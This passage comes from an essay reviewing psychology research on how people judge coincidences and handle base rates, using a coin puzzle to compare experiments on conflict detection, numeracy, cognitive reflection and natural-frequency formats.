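Other experiments tested whether people can sense the strength of the evidence, leaving the prior aside. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2001), in *Randomness and Coincidences*, asked 93 Stanford students to imagine meeting groups of people and learning their birthdays, then to rate how big a coincidence each set of dates would be. Any four particular birthdays are equally improbable, but four people born on 4 October make a much bigger coincidence than four people born on 14 May, 8 July, 21 August and 25 December. Griffiths and Tenenbaum argued that people respond to the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the dates are if something other than chance brought the group together.

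They calculated this ratio for 14 kinds of group, including two people with the same birthday, four born in the same week, and four with the same birthday among eight people. The students' ratings closely matched the likelihood ratios in order, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Another 120 students rated how random the same dates seemed, and their ratings were nearly the reverse of the first group's, with a correlation of −0.94.

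In Griffiths's thesis, 235 students did a similar task with maps of bombs falling on London. Each map showed between 20 and 200 points, and most had a cluster whose size, tightness and position varied from map to map. The students read that the bombs were equally likely to fall anywhere, and rated how big a coincidence each pattern was. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.965 with the likelihood ratio comparing a shared target with separate ones. Few people could have worked out these ratios on paper, so the students must have judged the strength of the evidence some other way.

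In *From mere coincidences to meaningful discoveries*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2007) ask why the sense that a coincidence is meaningful sometimes leads to knowledge and sometimes to error. They compare two cases from London. In 1854 the physician John Snow noticed that the victims of a cholera outbreak lived close to a water pump in Broad Street, and correctly took this as a sign that infected water had caused it. During the Second World War many Londoners thought that German flying bombs were landing in clusters, but R. D. Clarke later counted the 537 bombs that had fallen on 144 square miles of south London and found that they were spread as chance would predict. Griffiths and Tenenbaum conclude that people judge the strength of a coincidence well, but go wrong when they overestimate how plausible the new cause was to begin with.

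These experiments show how people rank pieces of evidence more clearly than how strong people think each piece is. To make the predictions fit the ratings themselves, the researchers had to compress the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, taking roughly its square root for the birthdays and its cube root for the bombs. People may use a scale from 1 to 10 unevenly, so the compression doesn't prove that they underrate strong evidence. But someone who can tell that ten heads are stronger evidence than five may still not know how much stronger.

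*How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* objects more broadly that researchers who describe a judgment with a probabilistic model often call the judgment rational or optimal without justification. The fitted priors in the experiment on psychic powers illustrate the problem, because a very low prior and a weak response to strong evidence can produce the same answer.

However, some poor judgments about coins may reflect a hard problem rather than bad intuition. Williams and Griffiths, in *Why Are People Bad At Randomness*, found that people often can't tell whether a sequence of tosses came from a fair coin or a biased one, partly because the sequences contain little evidence. The likelihood ratio above shows that ten tosses can provide strong evidence that a coin is biased, but only weak evidence that it is fair. Five heads in ten tosses are only 2.7 times as probable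 from a fair coin as from one of unknown bias, while ten heads are 93 times as probable from the coin of unknown bias.

None of this research shows that people could apply the same sense to the bag of coins. The students filled in questionnaires at their own pace, so they may have had time to reflect. They also drew on their own beliefs about psychic powers and drugs. Griffiths suggests that people may use priors learned from long experience better than base rates given by an experimenter, and the puzzle's prior is a given base rate. A solver who reacts to ten heads as they would with any ordinary coin may feel that the odds are about even and be right by luck. The same feeling would be badly wrong for a bag of 100 coins, where the answer is 91%, or for a bag of a million, where it is 0.1%.

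### Base rates that conflict with a description

Problems that state a base rate are a better test of whether people take it in. *Conflict monitoring in dual process theories of thinking* (De Neys and Glumicic, 2008) gives an example in which a study involved 995 nurses and five doctors. Paul, a randomly chosen participant, is 34, lives in a beautiful home in a posh suburb, is well spoken and interested in politics, and invests a lot of time in his career. Is Paul more likely to be a nurse or a doctor?

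The description suggests a doctor and the base rate suggests a nurse. As with Jack in the lawyer–engineer problem, nobody can calculate an exact answer. But "doctor" is the better choice only if the description is more than 199 times as probable for a doctor as for a nurse, which seems unlikely for a nice house and an interest in politics.

Most people chose the answer that matched the description, but De Neys and Glumicic found that they took longer when the base rate conflicted with it. If they had missed the base rate, they should have answered just as quickly as when the two agreed. They were also more likely to look back at the base rates in conflicting problems and to remember them afterwards. Yet participants hardly ever mentioned the base rates when thinking aloud, as Franssens and De Neys recount in *The effortless nature of conflict detection during thinking*. People seem to have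 taken in the base rates enough to slow down, but they didn't include them in the reasons they gave.

In later experiments, De Neys and colleagues also found that people were less confident in their answers to conflicting problems, and that brain scans showed more activity in a region researchers associate with detecting conflict. In *Fast and slow thinking*, Bago, Frey and colleagues recorded electrical activity in the brain, which gives much more precise timing than scans, and reported that sensitivity to the conflict appeared early. Dujmović and Valerjev, in *The influence of conflict monitoring on meta-reasoning and response times*, also found that people answered conflicting problems more slowly and less confidently, but some participants were much more sensitive to the conflict than others.

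Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler suspected that the conflict was easy to notice only because a ratio of 995 to 5 is so extreme. They ran five experiments with 208 students in total, who each answered 18 problems. Some problems asked which of two university subjects a student was taking, and others came from De Neys and Glumicic. The table shows how often participants chose the larger group when the description pointed to the smaller one, and how much longer each answer took than when the description and base rate agreed.

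| Base rates | Chose the larger group | Extra time, answer fits description | Extra time, answer fits base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| University subjects, no numbers | 21% | 0.0 s | 3.2 s |
| University subjects, about 70 to 30 | 39% | 0.7 s | 3.1 s |
| University subjects, about 995 to 5 | 59% | 2.2 s | 3.0 s |
| De Neys and Glumicic's problems, about 995 to 5 | 24% | 2.3 s | 5.1 s |
| De Neys and Glumicic's problems, about 70 to 30 | 26% | 0.5 s | 2.7 s |

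People who went with the description were reliably slower only when the base rates were extreme. De Neys and Franssens had found signs of conflict at 90 to 10, so Pennycook and colleagues concluded that people start to notice the conflict reliably somewhere between 70% and 90%. The evidence for this threshold is not strong. When the researchers directly compared the extra time across base-rate levels, the difference was clear in seconds but only borderline on the logarithmic scale they used for their main analysis. Response time may also miss slight doubts that another measure would pick up.

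In the standard puzzle, 99.9% of the coins are fair, a more extreme base rate than 995 out of 1,000. If the finding carries over, people who answer 99.9% should feel some unease about their answer. The standard theory could still explain that answer as a failure to act on the unease. But this is different from never noticing the base rate, and advice to remember it would be less useful to someone who has already noticed it.

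### Answering twice

Slower answers show that people noticed the base rate at some point, but not whether it affected their first thoughts. To find out, researchers have people answer the same problem twice, first with whatever comes to mind and then after as much thought as they like.

In one such experiment, 62 volunteers from the University of Saskatchewan estimated the probability that Paul was a nurse and made similar estimates for other people. Half of them saw base rates such as 995 to 5, and the other half saw the same descriptions without the numbers. After 12 seconds the text changed colour and turned to italics to remind them to give the first answer that came to mind.

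The base rates changed people's first answers as well as their final ones, and people who saw the numbers took no longer to give their first answers than people who didn't. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people use base rates only when they reason slowly. The effect also appeared when the description and the base rate agreed, so people didn't need a conflict between the two to use the numbers.

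When the two pieces of information disagreed, though, hardly anyone combined them. First answers formed two clusters, one averaging 92% for the larger group and the other averaging 10%. Three-quarters of the participants gave at least one answer on each side, so the clusters did not come from two kinds of people. As in the urn and cab problems, people seem to have picked one piece of information each time, and here they did so within seconds.

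Further thought did little to bring the clusters together. When people reconsidered, they moved towards the base rate in about 30% of conflicting problems and away from it in about 23%. The moves towards the description were larger, so the average answer shifted slightly in that direction. Further thought brought people clearly closer to the base rate only when the description was useless.

Pennycook, Trippas and colleagues (2014), in *Base Rates*, tested the idea another way, by telling people to answer either from their beliefs or from the statistics. Conflict between the two affected people's estimates, speed and confidence under both instructions. Even people told to use their beliefs could not fully ignore the base rate.

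In *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*, De Neys argues from such findings that two-system theories go wrong when they assign each kind of answer to just one system. In those theories, only deliberation can produce the response that takes logic or probability into account. If people can also reach that response intuitively, the correctness of an answer doesn't show whether someone thought hard about it.

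Feiman (2023), in *Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence*, agrees with this criticism but thinks De Neys's own evidence has a related weakness. We can learn little about how two processes work on their own from an experiment in which one interferes with the other. A base rate of 995 to 5 might slow people down because they have an intuitive grasp of probability, or because a very large number next to the word "nurses" makes that answer more tempting. Both would produce the same delay, but only an intuitive grasp of probability would help people solve a problem about a bag of coins.

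The 12-second time limit in the Saskatchewan experiment was also generous. Participants in Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler's experiments, who were under no time pressure, took between 11 and 23 seconds on average to read a problem and answer it. The Saskatchewan experiment shows that base rates affect early, instinctive answers, but participants could have spent a few seconds reasoning deliberately before they gave them.

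### Choosing a group and giving a number

Even if people do have a quick sense of base rates, they need more than that to solve the coin puzzle. In the usual version of Paul's problem, people only have to choose the likelier group, so they only need to sense that the description is too weak to outweigh 995 to 5. In the coin puzzle, they have to give a probability, so they need to know both the base rate and the strength of the evidence, and how to combine them.

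People can weigh the evidence badly and still answer correctly when they only have to choose the more likely coin. Suppose they see a coin from the bag of 1,000 land heads five or fifteen times in a row, and say whether it is more likely to be fair or double-headed. The correct answer is "fair" after five heads and "double-headed" after fifteen. Someone who gives the prior a weight of 0.6, and the heads their full weight, will choose correctly after five heads but put the chance of the double-headed coin at 34% instead of 3%. Someone who gives the prior its full weight, and the heads a weight of 0.7, will choose correctly after fifteen heads but put that chance at 59% instead of 97%.

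After ten heads, it is almost impossible even to judge by feel which kind of coin is more likely. The odds favor the double-headed coin by 1,024 to 999, a margin of 2.5%, and no experiment on intuition suggests that people can sense so small a difference. At best, people with good intuition could sense that the two possibilities are about equally likely. That would help them rule out both 0.1% and 99.9%, but they would have to trust the feeling enough to answer "about half".

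Participants in the Saskatchewan experiment did give probabilities, and the results suggest that people don't turn a sense of conflict into an intermediate answer. Participants could have expressed doubt about Paul by saying 40% or 60%, but most of their answers were above 90% or below 10%. The coin puzzle might be different, because both of its numbers are stated and the urn version of Bordalo and colleagues' problem produced a cluster of answers at 50%.

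Researchers could test this with coins by asking people to answer twice. They could give separate groups the same ten heads with a bag of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 coins, for which the correct answers are 91%, 51% and 9%. If the standard theory is right, first answers should be nearly the same across groups. If people quickly sense the base rate, first answers should fall as the bag gets bigger, even if they don't fall far enough. Asking people to choose between "fair" and "double-headed" could then show whether they sense which is more likely before they can estimate the probability well.

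### When more thought helps

Further thought doesn't always correct a first answer, although the standard theory treats it mainly as a remedy. A person can notice that two pieces of information conflict without knowing what to do about it. *What makes us think?* (Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2015) describes three stages. A problem first brings one or more intuitive answers to mind. If these disagree, the person may notice the conflict, which prompts slower thinking. The person may then reject the first answer (decoupling, in Pennycook's terms) or find a justification for it (rationalisation).

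In the coin puzzle, rationalisation can look like careful calculation. Suppose a solver feels sure the coin is double-headed and decides to check. The solver works out a fair coin's chance of ten heads, subtracts it from 1 and gets 99.9%. The arithmetic is correct and the answer agrees with the first impression, so the solver feels surer. But this is the inverse fallacy again, and more careful multiplication wouldn't fix it.

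A solver who knows the odds form of Bayes' rule can use the same minute to get the right answer, whatever their first impression was. If they see at once that the evidence from the heads nearly cancels the rarity of rigged coins in the bag, they can answer "about half" almost as fast as someone else answers "almost certain". So a correct answer can come faster than a wrong one, depending on what the person knows.

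The Saskatchewan results fit this account. The participants had no formula for combining a description of Paul with the number of nurses, 995, and extra time moved some answers towards the base rate and others towards the description. The researchers suggested that people spent the time deciding which piece of information to trust. When the description was useless, people did not have to make that decision, and more thought moved them towards the base rate.

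Yin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of hit rate and cognitive style on Bayesian reasoning*, tracked the eyes of 52 students who had never learned Bayes' rule as they solved a problem about breast cancer screening. The problem gave the share of women with the disease (1%) and the chances of a positive test with and without it. The students typically spent 40 to 60 seconds on the problem, but they looked at the 1% less than at either of the other two probabilities. The study was small, with the students split into six groups, and people can look briefly at a number and still use it. Even so, it shows that someone can think about a problem for most of a minute and give little of that time to the base rate.

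There is also evidence that deliberation helps. In all five of Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler's experiments, people who chose the larger group against the description took about three to five seconds longer than they did on problems without a conflict. They were also slower than people who went with the description, as we would expect if the base-rate answer often requires overriding an initial response. Franssens and De Neys found that people used base rates less when a second task occupied part of their attention. They argued that noticing the conflict takes little effort, while settling it in favour of the base rate takes more. *Prompting deliberation increases base-rate use* reports that people used base rates more when encouraged to think. It accepts that people have some intuitive access to base rates, but suggests that stereotypes may come to mind more strongly and that a lack of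 deliberation may still be part of the problem.

These findings are compatible with the mixed results from Saskatchewan, because using the base rate more doesn't always bring people closer to the correct answer. In Paul's problem, a person who thinks for longer and switches from "doctor" to "nurse" has probably improved their answer. Someone who switches from 99.9% to 0.1% in the coin puzzle after more thought has also used the base rate more, but is still about 50 percentage points from the correct answer.

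## Who gets base-rate problems right

Extra time helps only people who can use it. To identify them, researchers give participants base-rate problems and tests of numerical skill, reflectiveness or intelligence, then check which scores correlate with correct answers.

Johnson and Tubau (2015) review much of this research in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*. In one of their examples, 10% of people have an infection, and a test comes back positive for 60% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people. Someone with a positive result has a 25% chance of being infected. Researchers often present the same problem in natural frequencies, which are whole-number counts from one imagined population. Of 100 people, 10 are infected and 6 of these test positive, while 90 are uninfected and 18 of these test positive. The solver then only has to add 6 and 18 to see that 6 of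 the 24 people with positive results are infected.

Base-rate problems are much harder with probabilities than with natural frequencies. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) cites meta-analysis averages of about 4% correct with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. An ability can also predict success in one format but not the other. The table gives the number of studies in which Johnson and Tubau found that each measure did or did not predict correct answers. "Mixed" means that the measure predicted them only in some conditions or on some scales.

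| Measure | Probabilities | Natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Numeracy or education | 2 yes, 3 mixed, 2 no | 5 yes, 2 mixed |
| Intelligence | 2 yes | 1 yes |
| Cognitive reflection | 2 no | 3 yes |
| Thinking dispositions | 1 mixed, 1 no | 1 mixed |

A "yes" for probabilities means only that high scorers did better than low scorers. Most groups of high scorers still got fewer than 30% of these problems right.

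### Numeracy

Numeracy is skill in understanding and using numbers, fractions and probabilities. It predicts fairly reliably who solves problems stated in natural frequencies, but researchers disagree about whether it also determines who benefits from that format. Chapman and Liu (2009) found that natural frequencies helped only highly numerate people, and suggested that people need a certain level of skill before a clearer format helps them. *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science* (Brase and Hill, 2015) describes an earlier study that fits this idea. In that study, which used a prenatal test, natural frequencies helped obstetricians, who are probably more numerate than average, but not midwives, pregnant women or their partners.

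Hill and Brase gave people Chapman and Liu's problems again in 2012, but found that natural frequencies helped people regardless of their numeracy, although more numerate people did better overall. In a 2013 study, Johnson and Tubau found that natural frequencies helped everyone when the text was short, but only the more numerate when it was long and complicated.

Reviewers disagree about what Chapman and Liu found when problems were stated as probabilities. Johnson and Tubau report no effect of numeracy in that format, while Fenwick and colleagues write that more numerate people were more accurate in both formats.

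One reason for the confusion is that researchers can miss a real effect when hardly anyone succeeds. Suppose that 100 people, half of them highly numerate, try a problem that 4% of people get right. Even if all four correct answers came from the highly numerate half, a split that uneven would happen by chance about 12% of the time. By the usual standard, the researchers would report that numeracy made no significant difference.

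Ayal and Beyth-Marom avoided this difficulty in an experiment by making the arithmetic very easy. Participants saw percentages and needed only a single subtraction, such as 100% − 92% = 8%. Nearly 80% of the more numerate participants and about 60% of the less numerate got the answer right. When they also had to convert the answer to a frequency, the figures were about 70% and 34%. Numeracy evidently helps people convert between forms of a number as well as calculate. But a problem that needs only subtraction leaves out the main difficulty of a base-rate problem, combining the base rate with the evidence.

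### Cognitive reflection

The cognitive reflection test (CRT), which the psychologist Shane Frederick published in 2005, consists of questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the test-taker has to find the price of the ball. The correct answer is 5 cents. The answer that first comes to mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If people fail base-rate problems because they accept a first impression, as two-system theory holds, high scorers on the CRT should do better on those problems.

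*Role of numeracy and cognitive reflection in Bayesian reasoning with natural frequencies* found that more numerate and more reflective people did better on problems stated in natural frequencies, and that numeracy did not explain the advantage of more reflective people. The questions on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) are small sums, so a high score might have reflected only skill with numbers. Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer (2013), in *Ecological rationality or nested sets*, also found that CRT scores predicted success in their first experiment.

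When the problems use probabilities, CRT scores no longer predict success. Lesage and colleagues found no link, and neither did Sirota and colleagues in their second experiment, according to Johnson and Tubau. General summaries can hide this result. Sirota and colleagues write that "cognitive abilities and thinking dispositions" predicted success in both formats, which is true of the intelligence test they used but apparently not of the CRT. Fenwick and colleagues likewise cite Lesage's study when they conclude that numeracy, reflection and other abilities reliably predict success in both formats.

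Correct answers were rare when the problem used probabilities, which could partly explain the lack of a link here too. But in the same experiment by Sirota and colleagues, intelligence did predict who succeeded with probabilities, so there were enough correct answers for at least one measure to show an effect. The difference between the two measures may still be partly luck, since one link can just reach statistical significance while a slightly weaker one misses it.

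Johnson and Tubau suggest that reflection does little to help someone who lacks the skills to find a better answer. In the bat-and-ball question, anyone who doubts "10 cents" can check it by adding up the prices, then find the right price by trial and error. Someone who doubts "99.9%" in the coin puzzle can't check it unless they know how to account for the 999 fair coins. With natural frequencies, the person only has to notice that the 18 uninfected people with positive results belong in the calculation, and reflection may be enough for that.

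### Intelligence, enjoyment of thinking and effort

Two studies, one by Sirota and colleagues and one by McNair and Feeney, have linked general intelligence to success with probabilities. Both measured intelligence with Raven's matrices, a test in which people complete abstract visual patterns, so arithmetic in the intelligence test can't explain either result. In McNair and Feeney's experiments, the share of correct answers ranged from 3% on the hardest version of the problem to only 32% on the easiest.

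The evidence on thinking dispositions, meaning how people prefer to think rather than how well they think, is weaker. Sirota and colleagues found that people who reported a preference for rational thinking did better in both formats, but scores on a scale of open-minded thinking didn't predict performance. McNair and Feeney used the same rational-thinking scale and found no link with performance.

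Some of the differences between groups may come from effort. Brase and Hill report that paid participants do better than students who take part for a course, and that people paid for each correct answer do better than people paid a flat fee. Students at more selective universities also do better, probably because they are more able and more interested in academic problems. In a study by Cosmides and Tooby, 72% of paid Stanford students solved one natural-frequency problem. A smaller share succeeded when other researchers gave the same problem to an unpaid class at Brown University. If money raises the success rate, some of the people who fail without it must be capable of finding the answer but not trying hard enough.

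### When each person's own estimates fix the answer

The studies so far counted answers as right or wrong, which doesn't show how far off the wrong ones were. Ferreira, Assunção and Seruti (2023), in *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias*, measured the size and direction of each error. They used lawyer–engineer problems and made an exact answer possible by basing it on each participant's own estimates.

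Eighty students at the University of Lisbon did six problems each. Before each one, they estimated what percentage of each group would fit a description. A student might think that 90% of engineers and 30% of lawyers enjoy science fiction and writing code, which makes the likelihood ratio 3. The researchers then chose base rates that would make the correct answer 25%, 50% or 75% for that student. In odds,

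prior odds = odds of the intended answer ÷ likelihood ratio

For the answer to be 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, this student's prior odds would have to be 1/3 ÷ 3, or 1 to 9. The student would therefore read that someone had been picked at random from 10 engineers and 90 lawyers, and that this person enjoyed science fiction and writing code. The student would also be reminded of the two estimates and asked how likely the person was to be an engineer.

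| Correct answer | Median answer | Average answer | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 33% | 21 points |
| 50% | 50% | 47% | 18 points |
| 75% | 60% | 56% | 23 points |

The students clearly used the base rates, since their answers rose with the correct ones. The median answers were exactly right for two of the three kinds of problem. But individual answers missed by about 20 percentage points on average, so the medians were accurate partly because errors in opposite directions offset each other.

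Students did worst when the correct answer was 75%, where the base rate and the description usually favored the same answer. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that people were averaging the two. Suppose 60% of the group are engineers and the description is twice as probable for an engineer as for a non-engineer. The description alone would give a probability of 67%. The correct answer is 75%, higher than either number, because both pieces of information favor "engineer". Averaging them would give about 63%.

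The students also took a six-question version of the CRT. The researchers then calculated each student's average error and the average size of those errors regardless of direction. A student who gave one answer 10 points too high and another 10 points too low would have an average error of 0 and an average error size of 10.

| CRT score | Average size of error | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 22.7 points | −0.7 |
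| 2–4 | 20.3 points | −3.0 |
| 5–6 | 17.2 points | −11.9 |

More reflective students were closer to the correct answer on a typical problem, but their errors were more consistently on the low side. The least reflective students made larger errors in both directions, which nearly cancelled out. The less reflective students might therefore do better at estimating an average over many problems.

CRT scores correlated only weakly with the size of the errors (−0.23) and the average error (−0.25), accounting for about 5% or 6% of the differences between students. When the researchers analysed CRT, intelligence and thinking style together, CRT still predicted both measures, though only just significantly, and intelligence predicted neither. Students who said they enjoyed thinking made larger errors than others with the same scores on the other tests. This result is surprising and comes from a small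 sample, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

The low answers of reflective students look more like the result of giving the descriptions too little weight than of a small but consistent neglect of the base rate, which is how Ferreira and colleagues interpret them. For the student who gave estimates of 90% and 30%, the three kinds of problem would have 10, 25 and 50 engineers out of 100. If this student ignored the base rates, every answer would be 75%, which is 25 points too high on average. If the student instead ignored the description and repeated the base rates, the answers would be 10%, 25% and 50%, about 22 points too low on average. On average, participants thought that all six descriptions fitted the group being asked about better than the other group, so neglecting base rates should generally have pushed the average error up. Separate results for the three kinds of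 problem at each level of CRT score would help to settle which explanation is right.

### Reflection, practice and consistency in the card experiments

Reflective people are also better at distinguishing weak evidence from strong. In two-deck experiments, Augenblick and colleagues measured the weight people gave a card by dividing how strong the evidence seemed to them by how strong it was. Accurate judgments would have kept this weight at 1, but it fell as the evidence got stronger.

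In the first experiment, 500 people also answered three CRT questions. The weight was lower for a card that was 12 times as probable from one deck as from the other than for a card that was 1.6 times as probable. The difference was about 0.35 for people who got all three questions right and about 0.96 for people who got them all wrong. Both decks were equally likely at the start, so noticing a base rate couldn't help anyone. Reflection therefore goes with better judgment of the evidence itself, although even the highest scorers didn't respond fully to its strength.

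Practice was associated with a larger difference. Over the same range, the weight fell by about 1.1 in the first round and by only about 0.14 in the last of the 12 rounds. People also improved from round to round in the second experiment, which varied the prior and did not include the CRT. But they still distinguished poorly between weak and strong cards at the end, so a dozen or so attempts may not be enough when the problem is harder.

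Consistency was another good predictor in both experiments, with the weight falling more steeply for people whose weights varied more on other questions. In the second experiment, it also tended to fall more steeply for people who said they were less certain of their answers, but this link was not quite statistically significant.

### Mathematical training and a stock of methods

Tests of general ability can't show whether a person has already learned to solve this kind of problem. Fenwick and colleagues argue that researchers have spent too long on why people fail and should study the few who solve problems stated in plain probabilities. They suggest that these people draw on learned methods, which they call tools, after the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's idea that the mind has an "adaptive toolbox".

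Some of these methods are formal, such as Bayes' rule or its odds form. Others are ways of picturing a problem, such as a tree diagram or a table, which an experienced person may no longer need to draw. A solver might also know how to identify the group a question is about, use causes to make sense of the numbers, or restate a confusing paragraph simply. On this account, an expert knows more methods than a novice and is better at choosing between them.

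In the coin puzzle, one expert might multiply odds of 1 to 999 by 1,024. Another might picture about a million draws from the bag, in which roughly 1,000 double-headed coins and 1,000 fair ones produce ten heads. Both would say "about half", so their answers alone would not show which method each had used. Fenwick and colleagues therefore want researchers to record experts thinking aloud and to track what they look at.

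The most important evidence for this account is unpublished. Fenwick and colleagues report that mathematically trained experts can be highly accurate even with difficult probability formats, but they cite a manuscript "in preparation" and give no figures from it. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet specified or tested how people choose between methods.

Published studies support the account less directly. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have done better than most other groups, but in Krynski and Tenenbaum's experiments only about 25% of them solved a standard probability problem. About 45% solved it when the text gave a cause for false positives. In a training study of 515 law and medical students, those who were already better at mathematics gained more. Among medical students in South Korea, natural frequencies worked better for those who had never learned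 the formula, while those who already knew it often did as well or better by using it. These results suggest that what people already know affects how they solve such problems, but none of the studies compares experts with novices.

Professional experience with the subject of a problem is not enough, because it doesn't teach people how to combine a base rate with a false-positive rate. Casscells and colleagues asked a medically trained group how likely it was that a person who tested positive for a disease actually had it, if the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test gives a false positive 5% of the time. Only 18% gave the correct answer, about 2%, while 45% said 95%.

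If experts solve these problems by familiar routines, their scores on tests of reflection or intelligence should predict their accuracy less well than novices' scores do, much as a person who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 doesn't need to be clever to give the answer. Researchers could test this prediction.

### Why arithmetic isn't enough

People who fail a base-rate problem may be unable to do the calculation, may not see that they need one, or may calculate the wrong quantity. The measures in these studies roughly correspond to these different failures, but none isolates a single one.

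Some people can't do the arithmetic. Johnson and Tubau cite research showing that many adults have trouble multiplying and dividing fractions, and about 40% of Ayal and Beyth-Marom's less numerate participants failed a problem that needed only one subtraction. But arithmetic can't be the main obstacle for most of the students in these experiments. Even when a problem is stated in natural frequencies, which remove all the multiplication, on average about three-quarters of people still get it wrong.

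Others could do the calculation but settle for an impression. People with higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) do better on problems stated in natural frequencies, and people improve when researchers pay for correct answers, which suggests that settling for an impression is common when the remaining calculation is easy. But in the few studies that tested this with probabilities, reflective people did no better than others, so recognizing that an answer needs checking is evidently not enough to solve those problems.

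People in the third group calculate, or at least choose a number deliberately, but they answer a different question from the one asked. The table shows the answers that the five simple rules from *Heterogeneity of Rules in Bayesian Reasoning* give for the infection problem and the standard coin puzzle.

| What the solver gives as the answer | Infection problem | Coin puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| The base rate | 10% | 0.1% |
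| The chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true | 60% | 100% |
| 100% minus the chance of the evidence if it is false | 80% | 99.9% |
| The difference between those two chances of the evidence | 40% | 99.9% |
| The base rate times the chance of the evidence if it is true | 6% | 0.1% |
| The correct posterior | 25% | 50.6% |

Someone who uses any of these rules can get the arithmetic right. The doctors who answered 95%, for instance, had apparently subtracted the 5% false-positive rate from 100%. Numeracy tests don't measure whether a person knows which quantity the question asks for. This is the best available explanation of why people who are good with numbers so often fail.

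No study shows how many people belong to each group, because the same answer can come from more than one group. A doctor might say 95% after a deliberate subtraction or from a vague impression that the test is "95% accurate". Fenwick and colleagues describe follow-up experiments in which people whose answers matched Bayes' rule usually took longer and said they had used all three numbers. People whose answers matched simpler rules said they had used fewer. They may have thought the other numbers irrelevant or not stopped to consider them.

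Hardly any of this evidence comes from coin problems. The card experiments are the closest, but they tested how people judge evidence and used moderate priors. The medical problems usually state the false-positive rate, but in the coin puzzle the solver has to calculate the equivalent, a fair coin's 1 in 1,024 chance of ten heads in ten flips. Ayal and Beyth-Marom found that accuracy fell as problems required more steps, so numeracy may matter more for coins than for medical tests.

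The extra step could also help researchers tell the three groups apart. They could ask people who had answered the coin puzzle wrongly to work out a fair coin's chance of ten heads, and then to say whether the puzzle's answer would change if the bag held 10,000 coins instead of 1,000. Someone who fails the first question can't do the calculation. Someone who passes it but thinks the size of the bag makes no difference hasn't seen that the base rate matters. Someone who answers both correctly but still says 99.9% to the puzzle probably has the right numbers and doesn't know how to combine them.

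## Counts, diagrams, training and feedback

Some people have all the right numbers for a base-rate problem and still can't combine them. Stating the problem in natural frequencies helps because it does much of the combining for them.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, compared natural frequencies with the usual probabilities. Cui, Lo and Liu (2023), in *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, report that about 48% of participants answered correctly with natural frequencies and 22% with probabilities. *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* gives the counts from one of the problems, on breast cancer screening. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of these test positive, while 95 of the other 990 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, or about 8%.

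Later studies found lower success rates in both formats. A 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs, which pooled 226 estimates from 35 articles, found averages of about 4% with probabilities and 24% with counts. This gain of 20 percentage points is not far from the original 26. In research that Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) describe, counts also improved physicians' answers on all four diagnostic problems, and 46% of the answers given with counts were right.

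Most people still fail when given counts. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, found that this was partly because many participants turned the counts back into probabilities before calculating, which lost the advantage of using counts.

### The coin puzzle in counts

To put the standard puzzle into counts, imagine that someone draws a coin from the bag, tosses it ten times and puts it back, and does this 1,024,000 times. On average, they will draw the double-headed coin 1,024 times and a fair coin 1,022,976 times. About half of the fair-coin draws land heads on the first toss, about half of those land heads again on the second, and so on.

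| Tosses so far | Double-headed, all heads | Fair, all heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 1,022,976 |
| 1 | 1,024 | 511,488 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 255,744 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 31,968 |
| 8 | 1,024 | 3,996 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 999 |

After ten tosses, 2,023 draws have shown only heads. Of these, 1,024 are of the double-headed coin and 999 are of fair coins, so the probability that the coin is double-headed is 1,024/2,023, or 50.6%. The solver doesn't have to bring in the base rate at the end, because the 999 already reflects how many fair coins were in the bag.

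Imagining the 1,000 coins themselves, the obvious population, works badly because the expected number of fair coins showing all heads is a fraction, which people will tend to round. One coin is double-headed, and on average 999/1,024, or 0.98, fair coins show ten heads. Most people would round this to one and answer "one in two", which is nearly right. After twelve heads, the expected number of fair coins is 0.24. Someone who rounds that to zero will conclude that the coin is certainly double-headed, when the correct answer is 80%.

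Imagining a larger number of draws avoids fractions. If the bag holds N coins, one of them double-headed, and the run is n heads long, then N × 2ⁿ draws should give 2ⁿ all-heads runs from the double-headed coin and N − 1 from fair coins. Thinking of separate draws also makes it harder to confuse the problem with one in which someone tosses every coin in the bag and picks one of those that landed all heads.

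Replacing percentages with whole numbers is not enough. In "One coin in 1,000 is double-headed, and one fair coin in 1,024 shows ten heads", the two statements refer to different populations, so the solver still has to combine them. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage have argued that many of their critics overlooked this difference between natural frequencies and other frequencies.

In most experiments the researchers supply the counts. People given the coin puzzle in its usual wording have to choose a population and do the halving themselves, so the 24% average probably overstates how many would solve it this way without help.

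### Why counts help

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's explanation, known as the ecological rationality account, is that counts require less arithmetic and resemble the way people have always learned about chance, by meeting one case after another. Percentages are a recent invention. They compare the mind to a calculator built for Arabic numerals, which fails with Roman numerals even though it can do the sum. Cosmides and Tooby went further and proposed that people have evolved mechanisms that take in frequencies and produce frequencies.

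Supporters of the nested-sets account think counts help because they make it easy to see which groups are contained in others. In the screening problem, the 8 women with cancer and a positive test are plainly part of the 103 women with a positive test. On this view, any presentation that makes these relationships equally clear should work equally well, even without counts.

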